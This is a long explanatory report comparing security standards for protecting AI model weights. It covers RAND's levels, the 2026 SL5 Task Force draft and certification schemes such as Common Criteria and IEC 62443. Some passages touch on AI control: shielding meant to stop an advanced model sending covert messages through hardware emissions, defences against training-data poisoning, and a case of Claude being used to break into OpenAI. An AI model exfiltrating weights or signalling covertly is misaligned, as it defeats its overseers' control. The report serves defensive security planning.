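| Outside testing | Whether testers received the code, designs and login details | Whether the team is "elite" and its funding "substantial" |
| Traps | Whether a decoy exists and sets off an alert | Whether it would fool a capable thief |

The measurable items would be easier to certify, but they aren't always the important ones. A company could hire 24 mediocre security staff, install every update on time and still give researchers a function that leaks the weights.

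RAND also borrows security measures from NIST's SP 800-171 and level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), two US schemes for defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC level 3 includes an official assessment, which RAND expressly leaves out, so a developer can say it has adopted the measures without anybody having checked.

### What developers and the EU promise

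Developers' own policies describe the attacker in different ways. In 2024 Anthropic set a security standard for its more dangerous models that covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted attacks by states. It excluded states that target the company with novel methods, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely threats to its weights and follow recognised industry frameworks, adding to them where necessary. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

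Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to RAND's levels by number and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework from the same year lists types of controls, including access management and independent audits, without using RAND's scale. To work out which of the three companies promises the most, a reader has to compare a list of attackers, a numbered level and a list of controls.

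The third draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, called for developers of the most capable models to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final Code, published that July, doesn't name SL3. Each company that signs must instead define a "security goal" stating which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The duty no longer applies once a model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

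The Code also lists security measures, and a company may replace one with another that achieves the same objective. This comes close to combining a fixed attacker with site-by-site argument, but the Code specifies only the kind of attacker, not the attacker's resources. "Outsiders who don't work for a state" could mean a lone hacker with $1,000 or a syndicate with $1 million, so two companies could both comply while preparing for very different attacks.

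Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission enforces this requirement through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU has not published the level of attacker that developers must protect against.

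### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

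Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious by RAND's own standards, since an SL3 test gives the testers code, designs and an employee's login. Reviewers without that access can't check whether two people really approve each change, or how much data a research server can send out.

Confirming that a company meets Level 3 requires someone with inside access, but outsiders may be able to show that it falls short. The levels are cumulative, so on a strict reading a company fails if it lacks even one measure required at Level 3 or below. Outsiders might learn of a missing measure from a published policy, a former employee or a security incident.

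Anthropic's own statements support part of the criticism. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. The company said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using novel chains of zero-days, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard.

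Anthropic's admission about insiders may matter for level 3, but its admission about states does not, because the level was never designed to stop them. RAND's OC3 category includes a disgruntled engineer with significant access, whereas an agent whom a foreign intelligence service trained and placed in the company belongs to OC4. If "sophisticated insiders" means only such agents, Anthropic could exclude them and still meet SL3. If it also covers an engineer who handles weights every day, Anthropic would fall short of SL3 on one of the main threats it is meant to stop.

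Other evidence is also hard to convert into a level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, rates the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also points out that outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April, on the day of its limited release. The incident did not expose the weights, but SL3's rules for suppliers should prevent this kind of weakness.

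In September, three researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that this was part of a bug-hunting programme. Three people are well within OC3's limit of ten, so the break-in counts against an SL3 rating if it brought them closer to the weights, but it is weak evidence if they reached only systems with no route to the weights. The programme itself is mildly encouraging, since RAND expects companies to run one from SL2 upwards.

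Rosen's verdict and the essay's could both be correct. A company that has 90 per cent of the SL3 measures is both "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and "not even fully" at it. RAND hasn't published a pass mark, a list of acceptable evidence or a rule for which of a company's sites count, so neither side can prove the other wrong. An inspector with access could establish the facts about Anthropic's systems, but would still need those rules to turn them into a rating.

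The rating matters because the remedies could slow the development of new models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen's list includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies "should frankly be required" to do much more. A company that moves first is delayed while its rivals carry on, and without an agreed inspection it can't prove to customers that its security is better.

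## Level 5: the draft standard for protection against states

RAND designed SL4 and SL5 for the attackers that SL3 leaves out, mainly intelligence services and other state hacking groups. RAND argues that a defender facing these attackers can't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and has to build the protection into specialised hardware. Doing so can change the layout of a whole data centre.

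### What RAND adds at levels 4 and 5

At SL4 the weights stay in a "protected setup", which can be a single machine or an entire data centre. If the developer rents from a cloud provider, the hardware it uses needs at least its own room. Every connection out of the setup runs through simple chips that handle a short list of requests and can't run any other code. The total data leaving over the network each year must be limited to a small share of the weights' size, and RAND suggests 5 per cent. When available, the accelerators should also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for routine use in 2024.

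Level 5 also requires the company to expand its security team to about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state hacking operations, and to let the team veto product decisions. The company must vet its investors, since one of them might press it to weaken security. Guards and electronic locks must prevent even two employees acting together from reaching the machines without someone else's approval. RAND also suggests installing software inside the isolated system that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that any success would reveal that the isolation has failed.

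For training and research at SL5, RAND proposes a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, no disc used to carry data out may hold more than a hundredth of the weights, and total output by all routes may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Customers need a connection, so for them RAND proposes sealed devices modelled on the tamper-proof modules that guard very sensitive encryption keys. The devices would run or fine-tune the model but have no function for releasing the weights. In 2024 they still needed research and development.

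Nobody enters an SL5 setup unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If something breaks on the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the repair is urgent.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

RAND's benchmark gives a builder goals and examples, but not a specification. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to write one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, lead the project. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version, 0.1, in March of that year as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security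 Agency (NSA), but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the contents.

The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion, but widens what the site has to protect. RAND dealt only with theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add protection for research ideas and the model's inputs and outputs, and protection against tampering and shutdown. They have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more to the company for internal use than as a product.

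The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, an approach the Foundation for American Innovation had recommended a month earlier. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks. For example, one requires an organisation to install entry vestibules at locations of its choice, and the draft specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area. Version 0.1 covers about forty controls, chosen because they take years to put in place. A complete version would build on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

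The company chooses any value that Thiergart and colleagues leave blank. Some of these values matter a great deal, including the limit on outgoing data.

### One closed network inside another

The draft splits the developer's computers into two nested networks. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can join several sites, including a research office in a city, over encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

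The Weight Enclaves, inside the SL5 Network, are the only places where software may access the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to study how Ashby's model stores a fact. At SL3 she could experiment freely with the weights in an isolated room. Under the draft, nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave, so she writes her program elsewhere, waits for it to pass testing and be cryptographically signed, and gets back a small result. If the program has a bug, she repeats the process.

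The rules are looser in the outer network. AI models may write experiments and run them there on confined machines before anyone has fully reviewed the code, because those machines can't reach the weights. The draft allows this risk because a company would lose most of the benefit of automating its research if people had to check every program.

### How slowly the weights could leave

Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the bandwidth of the connection:

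time = file size ÷ bandwidth

A two-terabyte file takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to send at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second. The table compares that with the times on slower connections, including RAND's two limits converted to steady rates. It also gives the times for RAND's "useful copy", which is a tenth of the full size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file, 2 terabytes | Useful copy, 200 gigabytes |
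|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5), or about 152 kilobits a second | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year (RAND, SL4), or about 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit. It allows 50 gigabytes a month, or 30 per cent of the weights in a year, and is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes. An SL5 site has to meet both limits because SL5 includes every SL4 measure. The SL4 limit applies to continuous connections such as network cables, so the monthly limit mainly adds control over discs and paper.

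Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave, but they don't specify the rate. Each company must choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and an appendix lists the right threshold as an open question. The company also decides how often to test whether data can escape.

Suppose Ashby's developer expects its model to be worth stealing for one year and wants to protect a 200-gigabyte copy throughout. The cap comes to about 51 kilobits a second. At four characters to a token, that is enough for about 1,600 tokens a second, so a hundred copies of the model writing 16 tokens a second each would use all of it. The draft suggests that the developer could save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by having it send out short research plans for weaker models to carry out.

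An assessor could easily measure the 51 kilobits a second, but the draft leaves the company to judge whether one year is the right period. A rival could choose 1 megabit a second, which would cut the time a thief needs to 19 days, and still call its site SL5.

The cap also makes it harder for a developer to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly by network. Anything above the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media. Conventional training across sites exchanges updates many times an hour, and if an update were as large as the weights, sending one at 51 kilobits a second would take ten years.

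Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could run reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) separately and exchange updates once a day by courier. A courier who carries two terabytes a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between deliveries. According to the draft, training over several sites may prove infeasible. In that case, a developer that can't get enough electricity in one place to train its next model might have to choose between training that model and meeting SL5.

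Some of RAND's experts had doubted such limits altogether, and according to the draft, the limits work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people legitimately need. If developers learn to make dangerous models small, the limits will stop working and the site will need other controls.

### Walls, doors and signals

All hardware on the SL5 Network, and every desk where someone uses the network, must be in a Red Zone. This is a sealed shell of walls, floor and ceiling that follows the US government's building rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and its walls muffle speech. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where sensors detect anyone who slips in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

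Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is left open in the room, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers. Staff can't lock a hall of running accelerators in containers, so Ashby would probably need guards who can arrive within five minutes, day and night.

The Red Zone's shell blocks radio signals, and its power supply is conditioned so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the mains. Inside an enclave, the racks that process protected models also need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so an eavesdropper on Ashby's road, 40 metres away, would receive about as much as one 4,000 kilometres from an unshielded rack. Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for this second layer: it backs up the shell, and it makes it harder for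 an advanced AI model to send messages by deliberately varying its hardware's emissions.

This shielding may be excessive. An architect would want the requirements settled before designing the building, but the appendix leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether an enclave has to be a separate rack, room or building. It is also unclear how far power, cooling and fire suppression must be separated between Red Zones.

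The government's building rules may not all apply either, depending on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the loss of research ideas. Two SL5 sites could therefore differ in the threats they resist as well as in their walls. The Task Force has since been working on this part of the standard. The agenda of NIST's July workshop includes a talk by Task Force member Luis Cosio on "AI705", an adaptation of the building rules to frontier AI data centres.

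### Accelerators that shut out the host computer

In an ordinary server, a host computer loads programs onto the accelerators and can read their memory. An intruder who controls the host can therefore copy the weights. The draft asks for accelerators that protect their data even then:

1. The accelerator uses a key built in during manufacture to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.
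2. The weights reach it in encrypted form, so the host sees only scrambled data as they pass through.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before it decrypts anything.
4. It runs only signed code, and encrypts all traffic to neighbouring accelerators.
5. It encrypts the results before the host regains access to the memory.

The chip also needs protection against someone who opens it up, because data has to be unencrypted while the chip computes with it.

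A hijacked host could still misuse approved code by combining pieces of it. For example, one operation might select a row of numbers and another might output a row. Each is harmless in its normal place, but run in sequence they could leak the weights row by row. The draft describes two defences. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, programmers could merge many operations into larger units and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. This second approach avoids waiting for the chip maker but gives the developer more work.

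Commercial chips did not meet these requirements in March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depended on a protected area in the host's processor, so the accelerator was not independent of the host. Chip makers also excluded physical attacks from their threat models. A developer can't add the missing features at the site, because they have to be designed into the chip before manufacture.

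### Five grades of staff

Governments vet people for secret work using police, tax and intelligence records that a company can't see. As a substitute, the draft sorts every position into one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical systems.

| Grade | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks and a disclosure form modelled on the US government's own. SenL-1 staff repeat the screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
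| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, acknowledging the two-person approval rule |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for those who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

Only staff vetted to SenL-5, the highest grade, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This would be awkward at Ashby if Guo and Tomlinson are right that hardware at the newest sites breaks every day. The developer would have to vet its repair technicians to SenL-5 or pay someone of that grade to escort each of them.

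The entry rule also fits poorly with the plan for research offices. Every desk on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher who never handles the weights would need either the same grade as the people who look after the weights or an escort all day. The SL5 Task Force's revised control from June 2026, *Personnel Screening*, applies to people with unescorted access to the enclaves. This would exempt most researchers, provided the entry rule is changed to match.

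The June revision offers two ways to vet staff. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate them itself, which gives the strongest assurance but may require a new law. Without one, the company would vet staff using the SenL grades, preferably with information from the government. Thiergart and colleagues had already said that private vetting has inherent limits and might not suffice for SL5.

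An OC5 attacker is well placed to exploit those limits, because an intelligence service can give its agent a clean history and referees who will vouch for it. To compensate, the draft requires two people, at least one with SenL-5, to approve important operations on the weights. This stops a lone agent but not a state that has recruited both approvers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring, and the Task Force has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to the same standard.

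### Suppliers and poisoned data

For hardware, the draft relies mostly on NIST's supply chain guidance. The company keeps a list of suppliers ranked by importance, assesses them continuously and passes its security terms down to their subcontractors. Its inspectors look for counterfeit or altered parts, if necessary with X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example by checking that a chip rejects unsigned code.

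The draft treats training data as another supply that an attacker can contaminate. Documents, images and code from outside first go into a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen everything for content designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave, and people review all flagged items or a sample of them. The company records which version of the detector checked each item so that it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

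The weak point is the detector for poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the kind SL5 is meant to stop. The draft requires companies to fund research into better detection, which may not succeed. A site could follow every step in this part of the draft and still train its model on poisoned data. Until the research succeeds, a certificate could fairly state that the site screens its data, but not that the site would stop a state from poisoning the model.

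### Why the requirements can't wait

The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In six months a company could disconnect networks, move weights and tighten its rules, but it couldn't construct a new building or design a chip. Chip makers settle security features years before delivery, so a customer who asks for one after the design is finished has to wait for the next generation. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and that some features can't be retrofitted.

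Long lead times are a strong argument for fixed levels, because a chip maker can design for a published requirement that several large customers share, but not for a reviewer's future opinion of Ashby. Publishing early is risky, though, because Version 0.1 leaves open several of the choices that a builder has to make first. If the Task Force later decides that racks need 60 decibels of shielding instead of 100, the companies that built early will have wasted money. If it decides that enclaves need separate buildings, those companies may have to start again.

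The schedule is also tight. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The reviews reported in December 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Neither assessment was official, but together they suggest a single level can take more than a year and a half. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

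### Who would declare a site secure

When a US agency builds a room for intelligence secrets, a government official decides whether to accredit it. The draft adopts the construction rules for these rooms but gives the accreditation decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager.

There are practical reasons for this. The government's process exists to protect its own secrets, which don't include a privately owned model. A chief security officer also knows the site better than a visiting inspector would. But the officer works for the company whose training run stops if the officer refuses approval. That company also sets the data cap, the thresholds for its poison detectors and the list of actions that need two people's approval. It could choose lenient values, meet them and truthfully report that the site complies.

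In their appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with certification by a government. RAND's levels rely on outside testers, who at SL4 must have a track record against foreign intelligence services. Version 0.1 includes no controls from the assessment and authorisation part of NIST's catalogue, though the finished overlay should inherit some from the government baselines beneath it. For now, a company could use the draft as an internal checklist, but a customer or a government would have little reason to rely on the company's declaration that it meets the draft.

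### RAND's simpler site

In August 2026 RAND published a design for an SL5 data centre that it says operators can build today with proven technology. RAND had called SL5 impossible in 2024, but it was considering internet-connected systems built from standard products. The new data centre would only run trained models, with little connectivity, fixed software and tight limits on physical access.

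RAND divides the site into strictly separated parts and links them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing to send a signal back. Engineers also check the rules for moving data between parts using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so RAND strips out every feature the site can do without.

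A system that runs a model is much easier to isolate than one that trains it. The software can stay the same for months, no researcher has to experiment with the weights, and only questions and answers must cross the boundary. Outgoing data still needs a cap even with a diode, since a one-way link that carries answers out could also carry weights.

Comer and Young (2026) set out the choices behind such a site in a March talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Users accept intermittent service with delays. The site has no ordinary networking, few physical deliveries and as few staff as possible. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". This directly challenges the overlay method, which starts from a general catalogue and adds to it. The Task Force could reply that a company still has to train its models somewhere, and that nobody can decide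 in advance what software a training site will run.

RAND recommends its design for national security work, emergency services and pilot projects, and urges those interested to begin detailed design and prototypes. So the claim that it can be built rests on the maturity of the parts, and nobody has yet tested a complete site against an attacker. A state could also steal a model's weights before they reach one of these data centres, if the developer trains the model at an SL3 site and then moves it.

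### The cost to research, and the replies

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the writing of RAND's scale, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants to start with small pilots that run models but don't train them. The US government would then help pay for the full-scale facilities and own them, while private partners operated them. Nevo thinks companies will spend too little on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a theft.

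Lost research time may worry developers more than construction costs. Thiergart listed several of their objections in the 2025 talk. US security clearances take too long, and a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Frontier engineers won't move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

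Thiergart's answer was to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary. In the 2026 draft, private vetting grades replace clearances, and encrypted links let engineers stay in the city. Models can run experiments quickly in the outer network while the weights stay locked in the enclaves.

The draft admits that the first two of these concessions each leave a weakness. Private vetting may fail against a state, and the Task Force doesn't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against one, even with several encryption devices in a row. Fixing both weaknesses would bring back government clearances and on-site staff, which the concessions were meant to avoid. RAND's experts had been divided on the same question two years earlier. Some thought weights could never be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access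 that far unnecessary or unworkable.

Nevo replies to the cost objection by proposing that the country develop the tools for SL5 now but apply them only when a model becomes important enough, so that research can continue at full speed in the meantime. This works well for software, vetting procedures and chip features. It is less convincing for buildings, because a shielded hall costs as much to build whether or not the developer ever disconnects it, and a company that doubts it will need SL5 has reason to delay the expense. Thiergart proposes rewarding companies that act early, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for sites that reach a given level. A government that offered such rewards would need better evidence of the level than a statement from the company's own security officer.

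## Products and barriers graded by the effort needed to break them

Makers of doors, smart cards and factory equipment have long paid outside laboratories to attack their products and grade the results. Several of these grades, like RAND's levels, describe the attacker that a product should withstand. Some express the attacker's effort in points, kilograms or minutes, which makes them more exact than anything yet written for AI sites.

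### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which customers will use it. It can choose its own requirements or adopt a published set for its type of product. An independent laboratory searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. A certification body supervises the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

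Someone with enough time and money can break almost any product, so the laboratory must decide which successful attacks count as failures. Common Criteria's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022*, uses a score called attack potential, which evaluators calculate by adding up points for each of five things an attack requires.

Suppose Ashby's developer buys a network gateway that limits outgoing data, and an expert sets out to break it. She studies her own copy for seven weeks, using documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. She writes special software and then needs a few hours of access to the gateway at Ashby.

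| Factor | Official points | Gateway attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2; then 4 for one month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six and 19 for longer | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible | 1 |
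| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** |

The total determines which grade of resistance the gateway can still claim. The grades run from VAN.1 to VAN.5, short for "vulnerability analysis".

| Points a successful attack needs | Attack potential | Highest grade the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | VAN.2 |
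| 14 to 19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | VAN.5 |

At 21 points the attack is in the "high" band, so the gateway cannot earn VAN.5, but it can earn VAN.4 if no easier attack works. A product fails if even one attack below the threshold succeeds.

Because the points add up, an attacker can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. A small group with excellent software skills and no special equipment has no place in RAND's single ranking, but the points still show which attacks it has the resources to carry out.

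The manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may choose a number between two listed ones, and a certification body may adjust the table for a particular technology, so small differences of opinion can change a grade. If the gateway's documents were public, the attack would score 18 and the gateway could claim only VAN.3.

AI agents could change scores by much more than that, because they save time and replace expertise. If an agent let a proficient attacker find the gateway's flaw in six days, time would score 1 and expertise 3. The total would drop from 21 to 12, two bands lower, even though the gateway itself had not changed.

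Certification bodies have some ways of keeping up with new attacks. When a manufacturer builds a certified product into a larger one, evaluators must reconsider old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. In *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if at least 30 days have passed between the last search and the final report. New editions of the standard also replace old ones by fixed dates. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), laboratories could not start most evaluations under the previous edition after June 2024, but they can start those requiring exact conformance to a published set of requirements until the end of 2026.

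### Four levels for industrial control systems

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the computers that run factories, power stations and building systems, which at Ashby would include the chillers and power supply. It has four security levels, SL1 to SL4, plus a level 0 with no requirements. These levels are not the same as RAND's. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* and Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* give the definitions.

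| IEC level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | An individual | None | None, as the harm is a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

The definitions give no budgets or headcounts, so readers decide for themselves which attackers each level covers. Schneider Electric puts hacktivists and terrorists at level 3, while LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) lists organised crime there. Both put states at level 4.

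The plant's owner divides its equipment into zones that share security needs, assesses the risks to each zone and chooses a target level for it. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, in *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), distinguishes the capability level, which a product can provide when properly set up, from the achieved level, which the zone has in operation. Ashby's developer could set a target of level 3 for its chillers and buy controllers capable of level 3. If a manager then opened an unprotected remote connection for the cooling contractor, the achieved level would fall below 3, even though the controllers' certificates would still be accurate.

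For years the certificates covered mainly products and their suppliers. In 2024 the certification programme ISASecure complained in *ISA/IEC 62443 IACS Security Assurance (ACSSA) Program* that plant owners still relied on a "patchwork" of assessments for their sites, although suppliers had widely adopted the standard. ISASecure introduced a certificate for operating sites in February 2026.

Accredited assessors read the owner's documents, watch staff at work, test equipment and check the owner's service providers. They rate procedures on a separate four-step scale, on which step 2 requires written instructions and step 3 requires proof that people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a review every year. An owner can meet a requirement in another way when the prescribed way is unavailable, for instance because old equipment doesn't support it.

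This is close to the mixture of fixed levels and individual review that a regulator might want for AI sites, but the owner sets the target levels and decides which systems the assessors will examine. A regulator might prefer to make both choices itself. A customer would learn nothing about Ashby's power supply from a certificate for its chillers at level 2.

The standard also says that security measures generally must not interfere with functions that keep the plant safe and running, so a login screen must not lock an operator out of an essential control. This priority makes sense for chillers, but for model weights it may be better to cut off all access during an attack, even if training stops.

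### Basic, substantial and high in the European Union

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for certifying digital products, services and processes at three levels. A product at the "basic" level should resist known basic risks. One at the "substantial" level should also resist attackers with limited skills and resources, and one at the "high" level should also resist state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the choice of level depends on how likely an incident is when the product is used as intended and how much harm it would do.

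A scheme may let makers assess their own products at the basic level. Higher levels require an outside assessor, and at the "high" level a national authority either issues the certificate or authorises another body to do so. Each scheme sets how long its certificates are valid.

The EU levels mean little until a certification scheme specifies the tests for each one. In EUCC, the EU's scheme based on Common Criteria, "substantial" corresponds to VAN.1 or VAN.2 and "high" to VAN.3 or above. A VAN.3 product has to withstand attacks that need up to 13 points. The invented gateway, which falls to an attack worth 21 points, could therefore hold an EU certificate at "high", and so could a version that fell to an attack worth 14. Because products at the same EU level can differ greatly in how strong an attack they withstand, a buyer has to look up the VAN grade to compare them.

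The framework has also been slow to produce schemes. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Act, and in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) it described the framework's implementation as "stalled". The cloud services scheme, the most relevant to data centres, still had no final draft the following month. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reports that member states disagreed over whether the scheme should cover more than technical risks.

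The proposal keeps the three levels and keeps certification voluntary unless another law requires it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would normally have 12 months to prepare a scheme and would evaluate each scheme at least every four years. Schemes would cover only technical risks, and separate rules would deal with risky foreign suppliers. The Commission also wants a new certificate for an organisation's overall security, or "cyber posture". That would bring the framework closer to certifying an AI developer, though not necessarily its data centres.

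*Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) describes a European method that can make evaluations more predictable. It still uses attack potential but estimates the work for each task in advance, so that a laboratory can plan around a fixed amount of time. A developer waiting to open a data centre would value a known end date, but testers who run out of time may miss a flaw that a patient attacker would find.

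### Tools and minutes

The British testing company BRE Global uses a much simpler measure for doors, walls and fences. Under its standard *LPS 1175* (2020), a rating consists of a letter for the attackers' tools and a number for the minutes the barrier held. A door rated C5 withstood tool kit C for five minutes. Eight kits and six times give 48 possible ratings.

Kit A contains 2.5 kilograms of small tools that are easy to hide. Kit C allows one person 10 kilograms of tools, including a crowbar and a cordless drill. From kit F upwards, two people attack together with up to 25 kilograms each, and kit H adds heavy petrol saws and cutting torches.

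The testers choose whichever method they expect to work fastest. They fail a door if they can push a person-sized block through it within the rated time. The clock runs only while they are using a tool on the barrier, so a five-minute test may last up to 20 minutes with rests and equipment changes. Most burglars would need those pauses too, so the rating tends to understate how long the barrier would delay them.

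A barrier's certificate depends on conditions that someone has to check at each site. BRE Global assumes that the wall around a door is at least as strong as the door. It does not test for climbing over a fence, tunnelling under it, or attacks with explosives, vehicles or guns. A separate standard covers burglars who try to stay quiet, according to *General Security*, a page from the British police scheme Secured by Design. The certification body, part of the same group as BRE Global, also audits manufacturers periodically to check that the doors they sell match the one it tested.

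### How far up the scales go

No test in these schemes shows that a product would stop an intelligence service. The table compares their highest grades and the terms of their certificates.

| Scheme | Who tests | What the certificate covers | How long it lasts | Attacker at the highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Independent laboratory, supervised by a certification body | A product in the conditions its maker describes | The issuing scheme decides. EUCC normally allows up to five years | Any attack worth up to 24 points |
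| IEC 62443 site certificate | Accredited certification body | A control system with its staff, procedures and service providers | Three years, with annual reviews | "Extended" resources, with no figures |
| EU framework | The maker at "basic" if the scheme allows it, otherwise an outside body | A product, service or process | Each scheme decides | "Significant" skills and resources |
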